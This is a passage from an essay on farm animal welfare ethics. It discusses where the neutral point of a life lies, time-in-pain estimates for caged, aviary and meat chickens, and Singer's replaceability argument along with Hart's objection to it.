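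A life can also be worth continuing even though it wasn't worth starting. If the fly-strike had been worse, at 20 units of pain a day, her lifetime welfare would have been −50. A breeder who could foresee this would have had a reason not to breed her. But a farmer who found her on the day she recovered would have no reason to kill her for her own good, since she would still have 50 units ahead of her. Similarly, someone who adopts a rescued hen and sees that she is now enjoying herself has learned that her life is worth continuing, but this doesn't show that anyone should have bred her.

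Yeates separates the decisions in the same way. A vet considering euthanasia should look at the period from now until the animal would otherwise die. A breeder should consider the entire life and breed an animal only if it can reasonably be expected to have a life worth living. That requires suitable surroundings, a breed capable of a good enough life, and a match between the two.

### Why suicide is a poor test of zero

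People sometimes describe the neutral level as the point at which someone would be indifferent to suicide. The philosopher Vera Flocke mentioned this comparison in a 2026 online discussion of her work. The comparison makes the neutral level easy to imagine, and it suggests that the level is very low, since few people kill themselves.

But suicide is a decision about whether to continue a life, and it depends on more than welfare. A person whose future holds more bad than good may stay alive because she fears dying or because her children need her. She may also underestimate how much mild suffering lies ahead. Someone who kills herself during a crisis might otherwise have had many good years. The lamb presumably has no idea that she could end her life, so the fact that she doesn't try to is no evidence that it is going well.

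Surveys have not produced a clear answer either. In *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*, Dupret and Plant (2026) collect eight survey results that put the neutral point anywhere from 0.56 to 6.05 on a 0 to 10 scale. The lowest figure comes from 70 people in Ghana and Kenya who were asked at what point life becomes worse than dying. Much of the variation seems to come from how the question is worded. In one British pilot survey, people put the point where life stops being worth living at 1.26 on average, but the balance between being satisfied and dissatisfied at 5.30.

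The estimated value of a life depends heavily on where the neutral point is set. Suppose a charity saves someone who then lives for 30 years at 7 out of 10. If the neutral point is 5, those years are worth (7 − 5) × 30 = 60 units of welfare. If it is 2, the same years are worth (7 − 2) × 30 = 150 units.

Dupret and Plant suggest that each theory of welfare may need its own neutral point. For a hedonist, it is plausibly the middle of a happiness scale, where someone is neither happy nor unhappy. If welfare consists in a person's overall judgement of her life, it may be up to her where the neutral point lies. *Lives not worth living* questions whether such judgements are accurate, suggesting that people remember their lives as better than they were from moment to moment, though its author is very unsure about this. Surveys show that people disagree by several points about their own neutral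 level, but they reveal little about a lamb's, because a lamb makes no overall judgement of her life.

### Suffering that no pleasure makes up for

A hedonist who adds up pleasure and pain assumes that enough ordinary days would make up for any amount of fly-strike. Some philosophers disagree. They accept that grazing in the sun is good for the lamb, but think some suffering is so extreme that no amount of mild pleasure could outweigh it.

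Magnus Vinding, who writes about the ethics of suffering, describes a utilitarian called Alice who thinks a mildly enjoyable experience has positive value but belongs to a completely different category from extreme suffering. On a view like hers, we could compare lives by their extreme suffering first and consider everything else only to break ties. If the worst hours of the fly-strike count as extreme suffering, the lamb's life is worse than an empty one, and another ten contented years would not change that. A lamb whose only pain was having her tail docked might still have a life worth living.

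The view has some appeal, since few people would accept an hour of being burned alive in return for any number of pleasant afternoons. But its defenders have to say where extreme suffering begins. A long series of pains could run from the burning to a headache, each very slightly milder than the one before. Somewhere in the series, a difference that the sufferer could barely notice must separate a pain that nothing can outweigh from one that enough pleasure can. Defenders might reply that the boundary is vague, as many boundaries are, though it is odd for so much to depend on it.

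Other views go further and deny that anything raises welfare above zero. Vinding, in *Minimalist versions of objective list theories of wellbeing*, describes theories on which welfare consists only in the absence of bad things. Illness is bad for the lamb, but perfect health is just the absence of illness. Likewise, being confined is bad for her, while full freedom can bring her at most to an untroubled state. On these theories, the most that any life can score is zero:

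lifetime welfare = −(everything bad in the life)

The lamb's 168 ordinary days then count for nothing, and her lifetime welfare is −138.

Vinding describes two ways of arguing for such theories, without trying to prove that they are true. One is to show that supposed goods are absences of something bad. The other is to show that they are useful only because they reduce bad things, as when company relieves loneliness. He also thinks these theories avoid some unattractive conclusions, such as that we should create happy beings in a world where nobody wants to create them, even if this means more extreme suffering.

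The main objection is that they condemn nearly every life. If nothing good can ever count in a life's favour, a single stubbed toe is enough to put an otherwise delightful life below zero. The free-range cow's life is bad for her, and so are the lives of most people who think theirs are wonderful. Vinding points out that these theories can treat premature death as bad in itself, so they need not imply that everyone would be better off dying early. This helps with the question of whether to continue a life. It makes matters worse for starting one, because an animal that farmers will kill young has one more bad thing in her life. (David Benatar also concludes that no life is worth starting, but by a different argument, about the absence of pleasure for those who never exist.)

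The view that extreme suffering cannot be outweighed implies that fewer lives are bad, because many lives may contain no extreme suffering. But a breeder cannot tell in advance which lambs will suffer extremely. If one lamb in a thousand does, a farmer who breeds several thousand will almost certainly create some whose lives are bad on this view. Human parents take a similar risk. People who accept the view can set the threshold for extreme suffering so high that hardly any lives reach it, but then most of the lambs with fly-strike may have lives worth living.

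A person could reject both views and still give extreme pain much more weight than its place on an ordinary scale suggests. This position seems more plausible because it explains why fly-strike could ruin the lamb's life without implying that a stubbed toe could.

### How British policy drew the line

In 2009, the Farm Animal Welfare Council (FAWC), which advised the British government, proposed grading animals' lives as a whole. Its report followed decades of policy aimed mainly at preventing cruelty and unnecessary suffering. UFAW's *A life worth living?* (2010), a review published by an animal welfare charity, describes the three grades:

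- An animal with a *life not worth living* would be "literally better off dead". Its keeper should quickly improve its life or kill it humanely.
- In a *life worth living*, good experiences outweigh bad ones over the animal's lifetime. Any pain must also be "necessary, proportionate and minimal", and the keeper must meet the animal's needs and some of its wants.
- A *good life* is substantially better than the legal minimum, with opportunities for comfort, pleasure, interest and confidence.

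FAWC wanted the middle grade to become the minimum legal standard. As an example of a life not worth living, it described a broiler chicken that goes lame between its second and fourth weeks, gets steadily worse, and dies because it can't reach food or water. Broilers typically live six weeks, so such a bird spends about half its life in pain and distress. FAWC also found it hard to see how hens in barren battery cages could have good lives. Ray and Schaffer, in their farm-policy column, quote its advice that assessments cover an animal's welfare throughout its life.

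Yeates thinks the idea is useful but argues that FAWC mixed up several questions. "Not worth living" could describe a life worth avoiding, a life in which good and bad exactly cancel out, or the life of an animal that feels nothing. More importantly, whether pain is necessary has no bearing on whether a life is good for the animal. A farmer who docks a lamb's tail without pain relief causes her needless pain, but she may still have enough pleasure to outweigh it. Even a bull that dies in a cruel fight could have had a life worth living before it. Yeates argues that FAWC's middle grade combines the neutral level with a rule about how farmers should behave. Both matter, but an animal can be above the neutral level while its keeper breaks the rule.

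He also shows that animals can be worse off overall if policy treats the neutral level as a line that none may fall below. Docking lambs' tails helps prevent fly-strike. Suppose that docking lowers each lamb's welfare by 5 units and that, in a flock of a hundred, it prevents one case of fly-strike, which would lower that lamb's welfare by 120. Docking then causes 500 units of pain to prevent 120, so a farmer who wanted the least pain would leave the tails alone. But if fly-strike would push that one lamb below the neutral level and docking would push none below it, the rule requires him to dock them all. Similarly, the rule could favour a cage system in which every hen's life is barely good over a free-range system in which most hens live much better but a few have lives worth avoiding.

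Webster questions who makes the judgement. An insensitive farmer may think a severely lame cow's life has worth as long as she gives milk, while a devoted owner may prolong an infirm old dog's life because the dog still gives and receives love. Neither animal has any say, which is a good reason to be wary of the person judging, especially if they have money at stake, but it does not show that there is no right answer.

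Green and Mellor later expanded the grades into a scale with two categories on each side of a neutral point. *Developing Recommendations for Cumulative Endpoints and Lifetime Use for Research Animals* defines the categories roughly as follows.

| Category | Balance of experiences | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Good life | Strongly positive | Care is well above minimum standards |
| Life worth living | Positive, but less so | Care meets minimum standards that promote some positive experiences |
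| Point of balance | Equal | |
| Life worth avoiding | Negative | Treatment or better husbandry can quickly put things right |
| Life not worth living | Strongly negative | No quick remedy exists, so euthanasia is the only humane option |

"Worth avoiding" is narrower here than in Yeates's paper, where it covers every life below the neutral level. The two lowest categories also depend on what a vet can still do, which matters when deciding whether to continue a life. The lamb with treatable fly-strike would be in the "worth avoiding" category until she recovered. To judge her lifetime welfare, a shopper or breeder would have to combine these stages.

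*Updating Animal Welfare Thinking* (Mellor, 2016) applies the scale to official codes of practice. Some early codes for caged hens and pregnant sows covered food, shelter and disease but allowed very severe restrictions on movement. Mellor thinks full compliance with such codes may at best have brought animals nearly up to the neutral point. He expects the scale to be more useful for motivating people to improve animals' lives than as a basis for regulation.

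The British government has since adopted FAWC's language without settling how to measure a good life. Defra's *Animal welfare strategy for England* (2025) aims for as many farmed animals as possible to have "a good life and not just a life worth living". Wemelsfelder and colleagues (2022) describe the idea of a good life as relatively under-developed scientifically.

### Does a life worth creating need a doctor?

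In the same 2026 discussion, one of Flocke's critics proposed a much higher standard. Flocke had argued that trying to maximize animals' total welfare could lead us to favour huge farms full of barely happy chickens. The critic doubted that even cage-free hens have lives worth creating. He thought a good enough life probably includes individual medical care, so that an animal would not die from an infected scratch or for lack of an operation. Hardly any intensive farm could meet this standard. He acknowledged that it might be too strict for chickens, who may not worry about their health care as people do.

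Another reader objected that no human beings had such care until about eighty years ago, and asked whether that meant no lives before then had been worth creating. Flocke added that most wild animals die young from hunger, disease, exposure or predators, so the standard seemed to require either transforming nature or getting rid of wildlife. The critic agreed that the standard was very demanding but kept it. He thought it possible that earlier human lives had not been worth creating, or had been worth it mostly because they led to better ones. He also found it suspiciously convenient that humanity had passed the bar so recently, and wondered whether the true bar was even higher.

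The critic's standard is hard to defend if it is meant to mark the neutral level. A lamb who never gets ill loses nothing by having no vet, and some animals that do get ill will have had enough pleasure to make up for it, as was surely true of many people before antibiotics. Medical care still matters a great deal to the lamb with fly-strike, since curing her after two days would spare her 96 units of pain. A lack of care lowers the welfare a breeder should expect, by an amount that depends on how often animals fall ill and how badly they suffer.

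The standard is more plausible as a claim about what we owe to animals we choose to create. Parents who could afford a doctor but refused to call one would wrong their child, even if her life were still well worth living. A farmer who breeds a hen may similarly owe her treatment when she is ill. That leaves open whether he may breed her at all if he knows he will not treat her, and finding the neutral level would not settle this either.

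Flocke said that she would want to be born into virtually any circumstances if the alternative were never being born, while her partner was, at least at one time, against creating anyone. Flocke accepted that estimates of how long hens spend in pain are not enough to judge whether their lives are good, because someone still has to weigh pain against pleasure. But she thought evidence should constrain such judgements as far as possible. Evidence about how long fly-strike lasts and how much it hurts could rule out many of the sums in the lamb's case, even if people who agreed on those facts still disagreed about how much pain her ordinary days could outweigh.

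## What measurements of pain say about farmed animals

The sums about the hill lamb used invented numbers, but researchers have made real estimates for a few farmed animals, mostly chickens. Many come from the Welfare Footprint Institute, a research group that estimates *time in pain*, the hours an average animal spends at each of four intensities of pain. The group counts any unpleasant state as pain, including fear, hunger and frustration.

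### From a broken bone to the average hen

The intensities differ mainly in how far the pain takes over the animal's attention:

- *Annoying* pain is unpleasant, but the animal can ignore it most of the time and still enjoy other things.
- *Hurtful* pain is hard to ignore. A hen in this state still eats and forages, though less than usual, and probably won't dustbathe.
- *Disabling* pain is continuously distressing and leaves no room for enjoyment.
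- *Excruciating* pain is intolerable even for a few seconds, as in severe burning.

The researchers first list the harms that animals on a given kind of farm suffer. They divide each harm into stages, such as the days just after a bone breaks and the weeks in which it heals. They use published evidence on behaviour, physiology and the effects of painkillers to estimate how long each stage lasts and how much of it the animal spends at each intensity of pain. They then multiply these times by the share of animals affected. If a condition causes 10 hours of disabling pain in each affected bird and affects 70% of a flock, the average across the flock is 10 × 0.7 = 7 hours per bird. They add up the hours from all the harms separately for each of the four intensities.

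A hen who fractures her keel, or breastbone, spends about 159 hours in disabling pain and 2,248 in hurtful pain. The estimates imply that this happens to about 40% of hens in conventional cages, so the average across all caged hens is 63 hours of disabling pain and 899 of hurtful pain. In cage-free housing, where hens fall and collide more, the share is about 64%, and the averages rise to about 103 and 1,445 hours. These averages include hens without fractures, so they may not match what any individual hen experiences.

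Other scientists might read the same evidence differently. For Rethink Priorities' *Interrater reliability of the Cumulative Pain Framework*, three animal welfare scientists independently redid four of the chicken estimates, using only the references the original researchers had cited. In most cases, two raters' 95% ranges overlapped by less than half, which suggests that all of them were too confident. The raters agreed more about the severity of brief, violent harms such as electrocution than about chronic ones such as infection.

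The Welfare Footprint researchers' original estimates were usually lower than the new ones, so the researchers had probably not exaggerated the pain. But their estimates were also lower for heat stress in slower-growing chickens, the breeds they recommend. Rethink Priorities could not tell whether the lower heat stress estimates came from general caution or a bias towards reform, because nobody had rated the same harm on both kinds of farm.

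### Hens in cages and aviaries

A conventional or "battery" cage is bare wire and gives each hen less floor space than a sheet of A4 paper. A furnished cage adds some room, a nest and perches. An aviary is an indoor cage-free barn, often with several tiers. The figures below cover the laying period, which the researchers assume lasts 40 to 60 weeks.

| Hours of pain per hen | Conventional cage | Furnished cage | Aviary |
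|---|---|---|---|
| Excruciating | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Disabling | 431 | 155 | 156 |
| Hurtful | 4,050 | 3,150 | 1,740 |
| Annoying | 6,670 | 6,090 | 2,020 |

Compared with a conventional cage, an aviary prevents 275 hours of disabling pain per hen (range 180 to 370) and about 2,300 hours of hurtful pain (range 1,200 to 3,400). A furnished cage prevents as much disabling pain as an aviary but far less of the milder kinds.

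The conventional-cage column adds up to more than 11,000 hours, though even 60 weeks contain only 10,080, because the researchers add pains that occur at the same time. Schuck-Paim and Alonso, in *Simultaneous affective experiences and potential for positive welfare*, give the example of an animal that lives for 60 weeks, is awake for 16 hours a day, and has both a mild itch and mild discomfort from the temperature. Each lasts 6,720 hours, so the animal's annoying pain totals 13,440 hours, which is longer than its life.

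Dividing a hen's hours of pain by the length of her life therefore doesn't give the share of it she spends suffering. Schuck-Paim and Alonso propose an adjusted figure that counts only the time she attends to pain. If she notices an annoying pain only a quarter of the time, for example, each hour of it would count as 15 minutes. They also suggest that when a severe pain and a mild one coincide, only the severe one should count. But nobody knows how much attention each intensity takes, and data on which harms coincide are scarce, so by default they still add up the hours of each pain. An adjustment would probably reduce the caged hen's total most, because she has more pains at once.

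### Are cage-free hens better off?

Campaigners have persuaded many food companies to buy cage-free eggs, but some people who care about hens now doubt that the effort was worthwhile. PETA's *The Failure of Cage-Free Housing Systems to Reduce Overall Hen Suffering* (2026) calls the improvement minimal and warns that the new systems can create new problems, some worse than the old ones. The online essay *Animal welfare has an evidence problem* says there is mixed evidence on whether going cage-free improves welfare overall. Coefficient Giving, a funder, had earlier examined the same question in *How will hen welfare be impacted by the transition to cage-free housing*, comparing cages with aviaries while still unsure what form cage-free farming would take on a large scale.

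Much of the disagreement is about nests. A hen who is about to lay is strongly motivated to find a secluded place, and a bare cage has none. The Welfare Footprint Institute attributes 324 of the caged hen's 431 hours of disabling pain to behavioural deprivation, all from the lack of a nest. One online critic doubted that wanting a nest is comparable to having a broken breastbone. If the frustration is classed as hurtful rather than disabling, the caged hen's disabling pain falls to 107 hours, which is less than the aviary hen's 156 because hens in aviaries break more bones.

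The same critic pointed out that the figures for peritonitis, an abdominal infection that can kill a hen, relied on two American studies. The critic also noted that the estimates left out bumblefoot, a foot disease that one of those studies found most often in aviaries. A researcher from the Institute replied that the egg industry had funded those studies and that the farmers in them were running aviaries for the first time. Data on 176 million hens in 16 countries give this reply some support, since deaths in cage-free flocks were not inherently higher than in caged ones and fell as farmers gained experience. But death rates are weak evidence of how hens feel while they are alive.

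Even if the critic is right about nests, the aviary hen has about 2,600 fewer hours of hurtful pain than the caged hen. Most of that gap comes from foraging, since the caged hen spends an estimated 2,240 hours in hurtful pain because she can't scratch and explore. Someone who thinks cages are as good as aviaries has to reject that figure too, or hold that the extra fractures in aviaries matter much more than the estimates suggest. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Better for Animals*, a review of evidence last updated in September 2025, concludes that moving hens out of cages is very likely a significant improvement, but that the overall balance of good and bad in their lives remains very uncertain. Both conclusions seem right, but only the uncertainty about that balance bears on whether anyone should breed a hen for an aviary.

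### Chickens bred for meat

Breeders have selected meat chickens for rapid growth. The birds' muscles develop faster than their bones, and many go lame. Welfare Footprint Institute's *The Better Chicken Commitment*, named after standards that campaigners ask food companies to adopt, compares a fast-growing bird that reaches 2.5 kg in 42 days with a slower-growing one that takes 56.

Slower-growing chickens raised to the standard live two weeks longer on the farm, but the estimates suggest they suffer less because lameness is less common among them and starts later. Each bird spends at least 33 fewer hours in disabling pain, a reduction of about two-thirds from roughly 50 hours, and avoids 25 seconds of excruciating pain. It also spends an estimated 79 fewer hours in hurtful pain, but this benefit is much less certain because the range runs from 260 fewer hours to 99 more. Our World in Data's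 *Adopting slower-growing breeds of chicken would reduce animal suffering significantly* adds that annoying pain increases slightly, probably because the birds live longer.

Both birds yield the same weight of meat, so this is a same-number choice, like the one between feedlot and free-range beef. The estimates suit this choice well because it only requires ranking the two lives.

Buying a chicken also helps to create its parents. They carry the same genes for fast growth but must live long enough to reproduce, so farmers severely restrict their food, sometimes feeding them only every other day. A fast-growing breeding hen spends about 2,000 hours in disabling pain and 4,170 hours in hurtful pain from hunger alone. If she has about 140 chicks, that is about 14 hours of disabling pain and 30 hours of hurtful pain for each chicken people eat. If we judge the purchase by the welfare of all the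 animals it helps to create, these hours add to the roughly 50 hours of disabling pain and 300 hours of hurtful pain that the chicken itself experiences.

Newer figures for meat chickens do include the parents. *The Welfare Footprint Framework can help balance animal welfare* (Schuck-Paim, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) revisited the switch to slower-growing breeds. According to Sentient Media, the paper found that the switch prevents 15 to 100 hours of suffering per bird, for about a dollar more per kilogram of meat. Poultry World's *Are higher-welfare systems really too costly or inefficient?* confirms that the estimates cover the parent birds. Foodservice Footprint's *Poultry pain can be reduced for a few pence* gives the cautious minimum as 33 hours of disabling and excruciating pain. The older figures fit the new range. Slower-growing mothers each have about 1,800 fewer hours of disabling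 pain, or 13 per chick, which brings the total reduction to about 46 hours.

The hen figures are less complete. They start at about 20 weeks, when hens begin laying, so they omit the rearing period. They also omit the breeding flock and the male chicks, which hatcheries usually kill soon after hatching because males lay no eggs. Roughly one male hatches for every hen, so people who buy eggs help to create almost as many of these very short lives as hen lives. *The Welfare Footprint of the Egg*, a forthcoming book from the Welfare Footprint Institute with more than 60 contributing scientists, will cover hens, breeders and male chicks from hatching to slaughter. It will analyse 140 kinds of experience, including far more harms than the current estimates cover.

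### From hours of pain to a life's balance

None of these figures says whether a hen's life is above the neutral level. Her pleasures are missing, the researchers counted only selected harms, and the four intensities are not on a common scale. To get a balance, someone has to supply the following sum:

lifetime welfare = (pleasant hours × their value) − (hours of pain × their weights)

People have proposed very different weights for the intensities of pain. Saulius Šimčikas, who estimated the benefits of reforms for hens, treated an hour of disabling pain as 6.66 times as bad as an hour of hurtful pain and 100 times as bad as an hour of annoying pain. He treated an hour of excruciating pain as five times as bad as an hour of disabling pain. Vasco Grilo, who compares ways of helping animals, treats disabling pain as 10 times as bad as hurtful pain and excruciating pain as 100,000 times as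 bad.

An aviary hen who lays for 50 weeks and is awake for 16 hours a day has 5,600 waking hours. Suppose that none of her pains overlap, that she enjoys every waking hour free of hurtful or worse pain, and that an hour of enjoyment is as good as an hour of hurtful pain is bad. She then has 5,600 − 156 − 1,740 = 3,704 pleasant hours.

| | Hours | Šimčikas's weight | Result | Grilo's weight | Result |
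|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excruciating | 0.04 | 33.3 | −1 | 100,000 | −4,000 |
| Disabling | 156 | 6.66 | −1,039 | 10 | −1,560 |
| Hurtful | 1,740 | 1 | −1,740 | 1 | −1,740 |
| Annoying | 2,020 | 0.067 | −135 | 0.1 | −202 |
| Pleasant | 3,704 | 1 | +3,704 | 1 | +3,704 |
| Balance | | | **+789** | | **−3,798** |

The same hen's life is worth living under one set of weights but well below the neutral level under the other. Nearly all the difference comes from how the two sets weight 0.04 hours (about 2.4 minutes) of excruciating pain.

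Those minutes are an average, too. A flock of 50,000 hens has about 2,000 hours of excruciating pain in total, and each affected bird has between one and three hours of it, so perhaps one hen in fifty is affected. On Grilo's weights, a hen who has none of this pain but is otherwise average scores about +200, a barely good life. A hen who does have it scores about −200,000, which outweighs the other forty-nine combined. So any given hen will probably have a barely good life, even though the expected welfare of the hens a farmer breeds is negative. If expected welfare is what counts, he should go by the average, even though only a few hens bring it down.

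The value of pleasure matters as much as the weights. Even with Šimčikas's weights, the aviary hen's life falls below the neutral level if an average pleasant hour offsets less than about 0.79 hours of hurtful pain. No one has measured how much pain a pleasant hour offsets, and a quiet hour on the litter is as hard to judge as one of the lamb's ordinary days.

Other errors could bias the sum in either direction. Schuck-Paim and Alonso warn that counting only some harms exaggerates the time an animal has left for enjoyment. But if some of her hurtful pains overlap, she has more of that time than the table assumes. The sum also starts at 20 weeks and omits her slaughter, so it doesn't quite measure her lifetime welfare.

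The conclusion about conventional cages depends much less on the weights. With Šimčikas's milder weights, the caged hen's total is about −6,200, and her pleasant hours would have to be nearly seven times as valuable to make up for the pain. Overlapping pains make this deficit look larger than it is, but the effect would have to be enormous for her true total to reach zero.

If we assume that meat chickens are awake 17 hours a day, and ignore annoying pain, slaughter and the parent birds, Šimčikas's weights put the fast-growing bird's life roughly 300 units below neutral and the slower-growing bird's roughly 350 above. The slower-growing bird's positive score depends on the same generous assumption that every hour without serious pain is pleasant.

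### Could anyone discover the right weights?

The Welfare Footprint Institute does not combine the four intensities of pain into a single figure because, it says, no existing weights have empirical support. A single figure would also hide whether an animal had a few terrible minutes or months of moderate pain. Combining them also requires assuming that mild suffering in many animals can add up to extreme suffering in a few, which some philosophers deny.

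Its researchers prefer to work backwards from a decision. Suppose a campaigner must choose between improving the stunning of broilers at slaughter and reducing lameness on farms. A typical bird stunned with weak electrical settings has about 70 seconds of excruciating pain, while lameness causes the average fast-growing bird far longer periods of less intense pain. They calculate that stunning should come first only if excruciating pain is at least about 3,000 times as bad as disabling pain. The campaigner can then judge whether that ratio is believable without choosing an exact weight.

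The same approach can be applied to the aviary hen. If Grilo's other weights are right, her life falls below neutral only if excruciating pain is more than about 5,000 times as bad as hurtful pain. At that ratio, one minute of excruciating pain is as bad as three and a half days of hurtful pain. Some people would readily accept this, given what burning alive is like, while others would find it excessive. Whether the ratio is that high is a clearer question than whether her life is worth living, but experiments on hens seem unlikely to answer it. Ethical experiments could not inflict pain as bad as the worst on farms, and there is no known biological marker for how much pain an animal has felt over its life.

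The lack of measurements of pleasure may be easier to fix. According to the Welfare Footprint Institute's *The Welfare Footprint Framework in research and teaching*, the method now covers positive as well as negative states. Estimates of how much and how long hens feel pleasure would replace the crudest guess in the table.

### What people have concluded

On a scale where a year in the life of a fully healthy hen is worth 1, Grilo estimates that a year in a conventional cage is worth −1.79, a year in a furnished cage −1.09 and a year in an aviary −0.80. On these figures, each reform improves hens' lives, but even life in an aviary is worse than non-existence. Someone who accepted his estimates would want farmers to move hens out of cages and also to breed fewer hens for aviaries.

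He is open about how much he had to guess. He speculated that hens have positive experiences whenever they are awake and not in hurtful or worse pain, and that these experiences are as intense as hurtful pain. A hen welfare specialist objected that furnished cages give hens almost no opportunity for pleasure, because they cannot dustbathe properly and dominant birds often keep the others out of the nest. If she is right, the figure for furnished cages should be even lower.

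Flocke, whose paper draws on the time-in-pain research, disagrees. She sees little evidence that cage-free hens have lives below the neutral level, and she described the belief that they do as largely an unverified intuition. She is right that the hours of pain don't prove that belief, since Grilo's result depends on a weight for excruciating pain that nobody has measured. But estimates that leave out pleasure can't show that these lives are good, either. For now, the evidence supports a fairly confident negative judgment about life in conventional cages, but no confident judgment about life in aviaries.

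Before researchers had counted hours in pain, the agricultural economists F. Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk rated farmed animals' lives from −10 to 10 in *Compassion, by the Pound* (2011), with negative scores for lives not worth living. Beef cattle scored 6, dairy cows 4, and caged hens well below zero. These scores were personal judgements by people who knew farming well, and another expert could have chosen different ones without making an identifiable mistake. Measuring time in pain is an improvement because a critic can dispute a particular figure, such as the hours of nest frustration, and see how the total changes.

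### Pigs, fish, cattle and sheep

There is much less evidence on other species. Animal Charity Evaluators thinks sows probably benefit significantly when farmers stop keeping them in gestation crates, which are too narrow for a pregnant sow to turn round in. Like the cage-free figures, this is a comparison between two kinds of farm, so it doesn't show whether sows on the better kind have lives worth living.

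Researchers measuring pain in fish have concentrated on slaughter. In a June 2025 study of rainbow trout, Welfare Footprint researchers divided death by suffocation in air into four stages, from the first alarm to the point where brain activity fades. Better stunning could spare trout some or all of these stages. But a trout's last minutes are a tiny part of its life, and an estimate of its lifetime welfare would also need to cover the months it spends in crowded water and whatever it enjoys.

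The Welfare Footprint Institute's listed projects on farmed animals cover hens, broilers, pigs and fish, but not cattle or sheep. Defenders of the larder argument usually have a cow or a lamb on grass in mind. Norwood and Lusk's score of 6 for beef cattle supports them, and an animal that grazes with its herd for most of its life plausibly does better than a hen in a barn. But no comparable estimate exists of how long cattle spend in pain from dehorning, lameness, separation from their mothers or transport, so the case for creating free-range cattle still depends largely on people's impressions of how they live.

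## Killing one animal and breeding another

Suppose a free-range cow has a good life. The farmer may have done nothing wrong by breeding her, but he will also kill her, and she will lose the good years she had left. It is a weak excuse that he brought her into existence, since parents could say the same of their children. Utilitarians can offer a different excuse, that the farmer will breed another cow to take her place.

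*Replaceability* is the claim that creating an animal with an equally good life can make up for the loss from painlessly killing another. Delon traces the idea to Jeremy Bentham, the founder of classical utilitarianism, who wrote in 1789 that when we eat animals "we are the better for it, and they are never the worse". But Bentham's reasons were that animals do not dread death and that slaughter is usually quicker than a natural death, and he did not mention creating another animal in that passage.

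### Five years lost and five years gained

Imagine a farmer with enough grass for one animal. His cow has five good years ahead of her. He can keep her, or he can kill her painlessly in her sleep and raise a calf who will also have five good years. If he keeps the cow, the calf will never exist. The argument that he may kill her has five premises:

1. The cow loses nothing by dying except her five good years.
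2. Because the farmer kills her, a calf will exist who otherwise would not.
3. The calf will have at least five good years.
4. Good years in a new animal's life make up for the same number taken from an existing animal.
5. The farmer has no better option, and nobody else loses by the exchange.

| Good years from now on | Keep the cow | Kill her and raise the calf |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | 5 | 0 |
| Calf | 0 | 5 |
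| Sum on the total view | 5 | 5 |
| Sum on the prior-existence view | 5 | 0 |

The exchange loses nothing on the total view, but it loses five years of life on the prior-existence view, which does not count the calf's years because she is a contingent animal. The two views disagree only about the fourth premise.

The second and fifth premises are easy to overlook. Miguel, in *Against Animal Replaceability*, illustrates them with a lynx that escaped from a Welsh animal park in 2017 and was later shot dead. If another lynx had been born at the park just afterwards and had an equally good life, that would not excuse the shooting, because the second lynx would have lived anyway. Similarly, if the farmer had enough grass for two animals, supporters of the total view would tell him to keep the cow and raise the calf, for a total of ten good years.

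The third premise is harder to satisfy than it looks, because frequent replacement loses welfare unless the killing is close to painless. McMahan (2015), in *The Comparative Badness for Animals of Suffering and Death*, points out that pigs can live about fifteen years but farmers tend to kill them at about six months, so it would take thirty pigs in succession to fill one natural lifespan. If the journey to slaughter and the killing cancel out one good month for each pig, a single pig that lived for 180 months would have a total of 179 good months, while the thirty would have 30 × 5 = 150.

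Singer compares animals, on the total view, to receptacles for something valuable, where breaking one doesn't matter as long as another can hold the contents. He warns against taking the comparison too seriously, because pleasure cannot exist apart from a being who feels it. He also argues that whatever holds for animals must hold for humans at a similar mental level. In one imagined case, parents can order a clone of each newborn child, modified so that its mind never develops beyond an infant's. Carers give the clones happy lives until surgeons painlessly kill them for their organs, and the fees pay for new clones. A modern Leslie Stephen could say that the clones have a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for organs, because they would not exist without it. Anyone who accepts this reasoning for cows but rejects it for clones needs to find a difference between them other than species.

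### Singer on who can be replaced

Singer gave replaceability its best-known form in the first edition of *Practical Ethics*, in 1979. He was then a preference utilitarian, so he judged actions by how far they satisfied or frustrated preferences. Singer uses *person* to mean any being that is aware of itself as existing over time, whatever its species. Killing a person who wants to go on living frustrates that preference and many of her plans. An animal without this awareness cannot want to go on living, so a painless death does not frustrate any such desire. The only loss is the pleasure the animal would have had, and another animal can have as much pleasure in its place. Singer concluded that animals without self-awareness are replaceable, unlike persons.

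Singer at first suggested applying the total view to beings without self-awareness and the prior-existence view to persons. He dropped this suggestion in the second edition, according to *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable* (2009).

Singer supports his claim about simple animals by comparing death with sleep. When such an animal falls asleep, it has no expectations, and when it wakes, it does not know that it existed before. If a farmer killed a sleeping flock and replaced it with another, the animals would notice no more difference than if the first flock had woken up.

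But an animal that wakes up gets the rest of its life, whether or not it can think about its future. In an online discussion of Singer's chapter, David Sztybel argued that a dog benefits from an anaesthetic without understanding what the drug does, and can benefit from future happiness in the same way. Singer replied that he was not sure simple animals have any interest in continued life, beyond whatever interest a possible animal might have in being born. The comparison seems weak, because the sleeping animal already exists and has something to lose.

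Lori Gruen raised a different problem in the same discussion. She argued that a cow who sets off towards greener grass wants something she can get only by living long enough to reach it. Singer agreed that animals look ahead to different degrees, and that killing an animal like this is wrong, though less wrong than killing a being with a clearer view of its future. Delon notes in *Valuing humane lives in two-level utilitarianism* that by 2011 Singer was giving most farmed animals the benefit of the doubt, and credited even birds and fish with some ability to anticipate the future. If he was right, his original argument for replacing simple animals does not clearly apply to the cows, pigs and chickens that people eat.

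### Hart's objection and the moral ledger

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart reviewed the first edition and argued that preference utilitarians could not protect persons either. They want to satisfy preferences as much as possible, and they allow a person's preferences, including the desire to live, to be outweighed by those of other people. So, Hart asked, "why cannot they be outweighed by new preferences created to take their place?" Suppose killing a woman frustrates ten of her plans, and her killer then creates a child who will form ten equally strong plans and carry them all out. The new satisfactions seem to replace the lost ones.

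Singer replied that creating a desire and then satisfying it is not good in itself. We don't make ourselves thirsty because we have plenty of water. People do take a walk before a good dinner to work up an appetite, but only because they already want the extra pleasure they expect from the meal. He proposed treating each unsatisfied preference as a debit in a moral ledger, which satisfying the preference only cancels. The child's ten plans then add −10 when she forms them and +10 when she carries them out, for a total of zero. The woman's ten frustrated plans still count as −10, so creating the child does not make up for killing the woman.

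Singer saw a problem with this view. It implies that it would be better not to create even very happy people, because they too have some desires they never satisfy. A child who forms a thousand desires in her life and satisfies 990 of them leaves a balance of −10.

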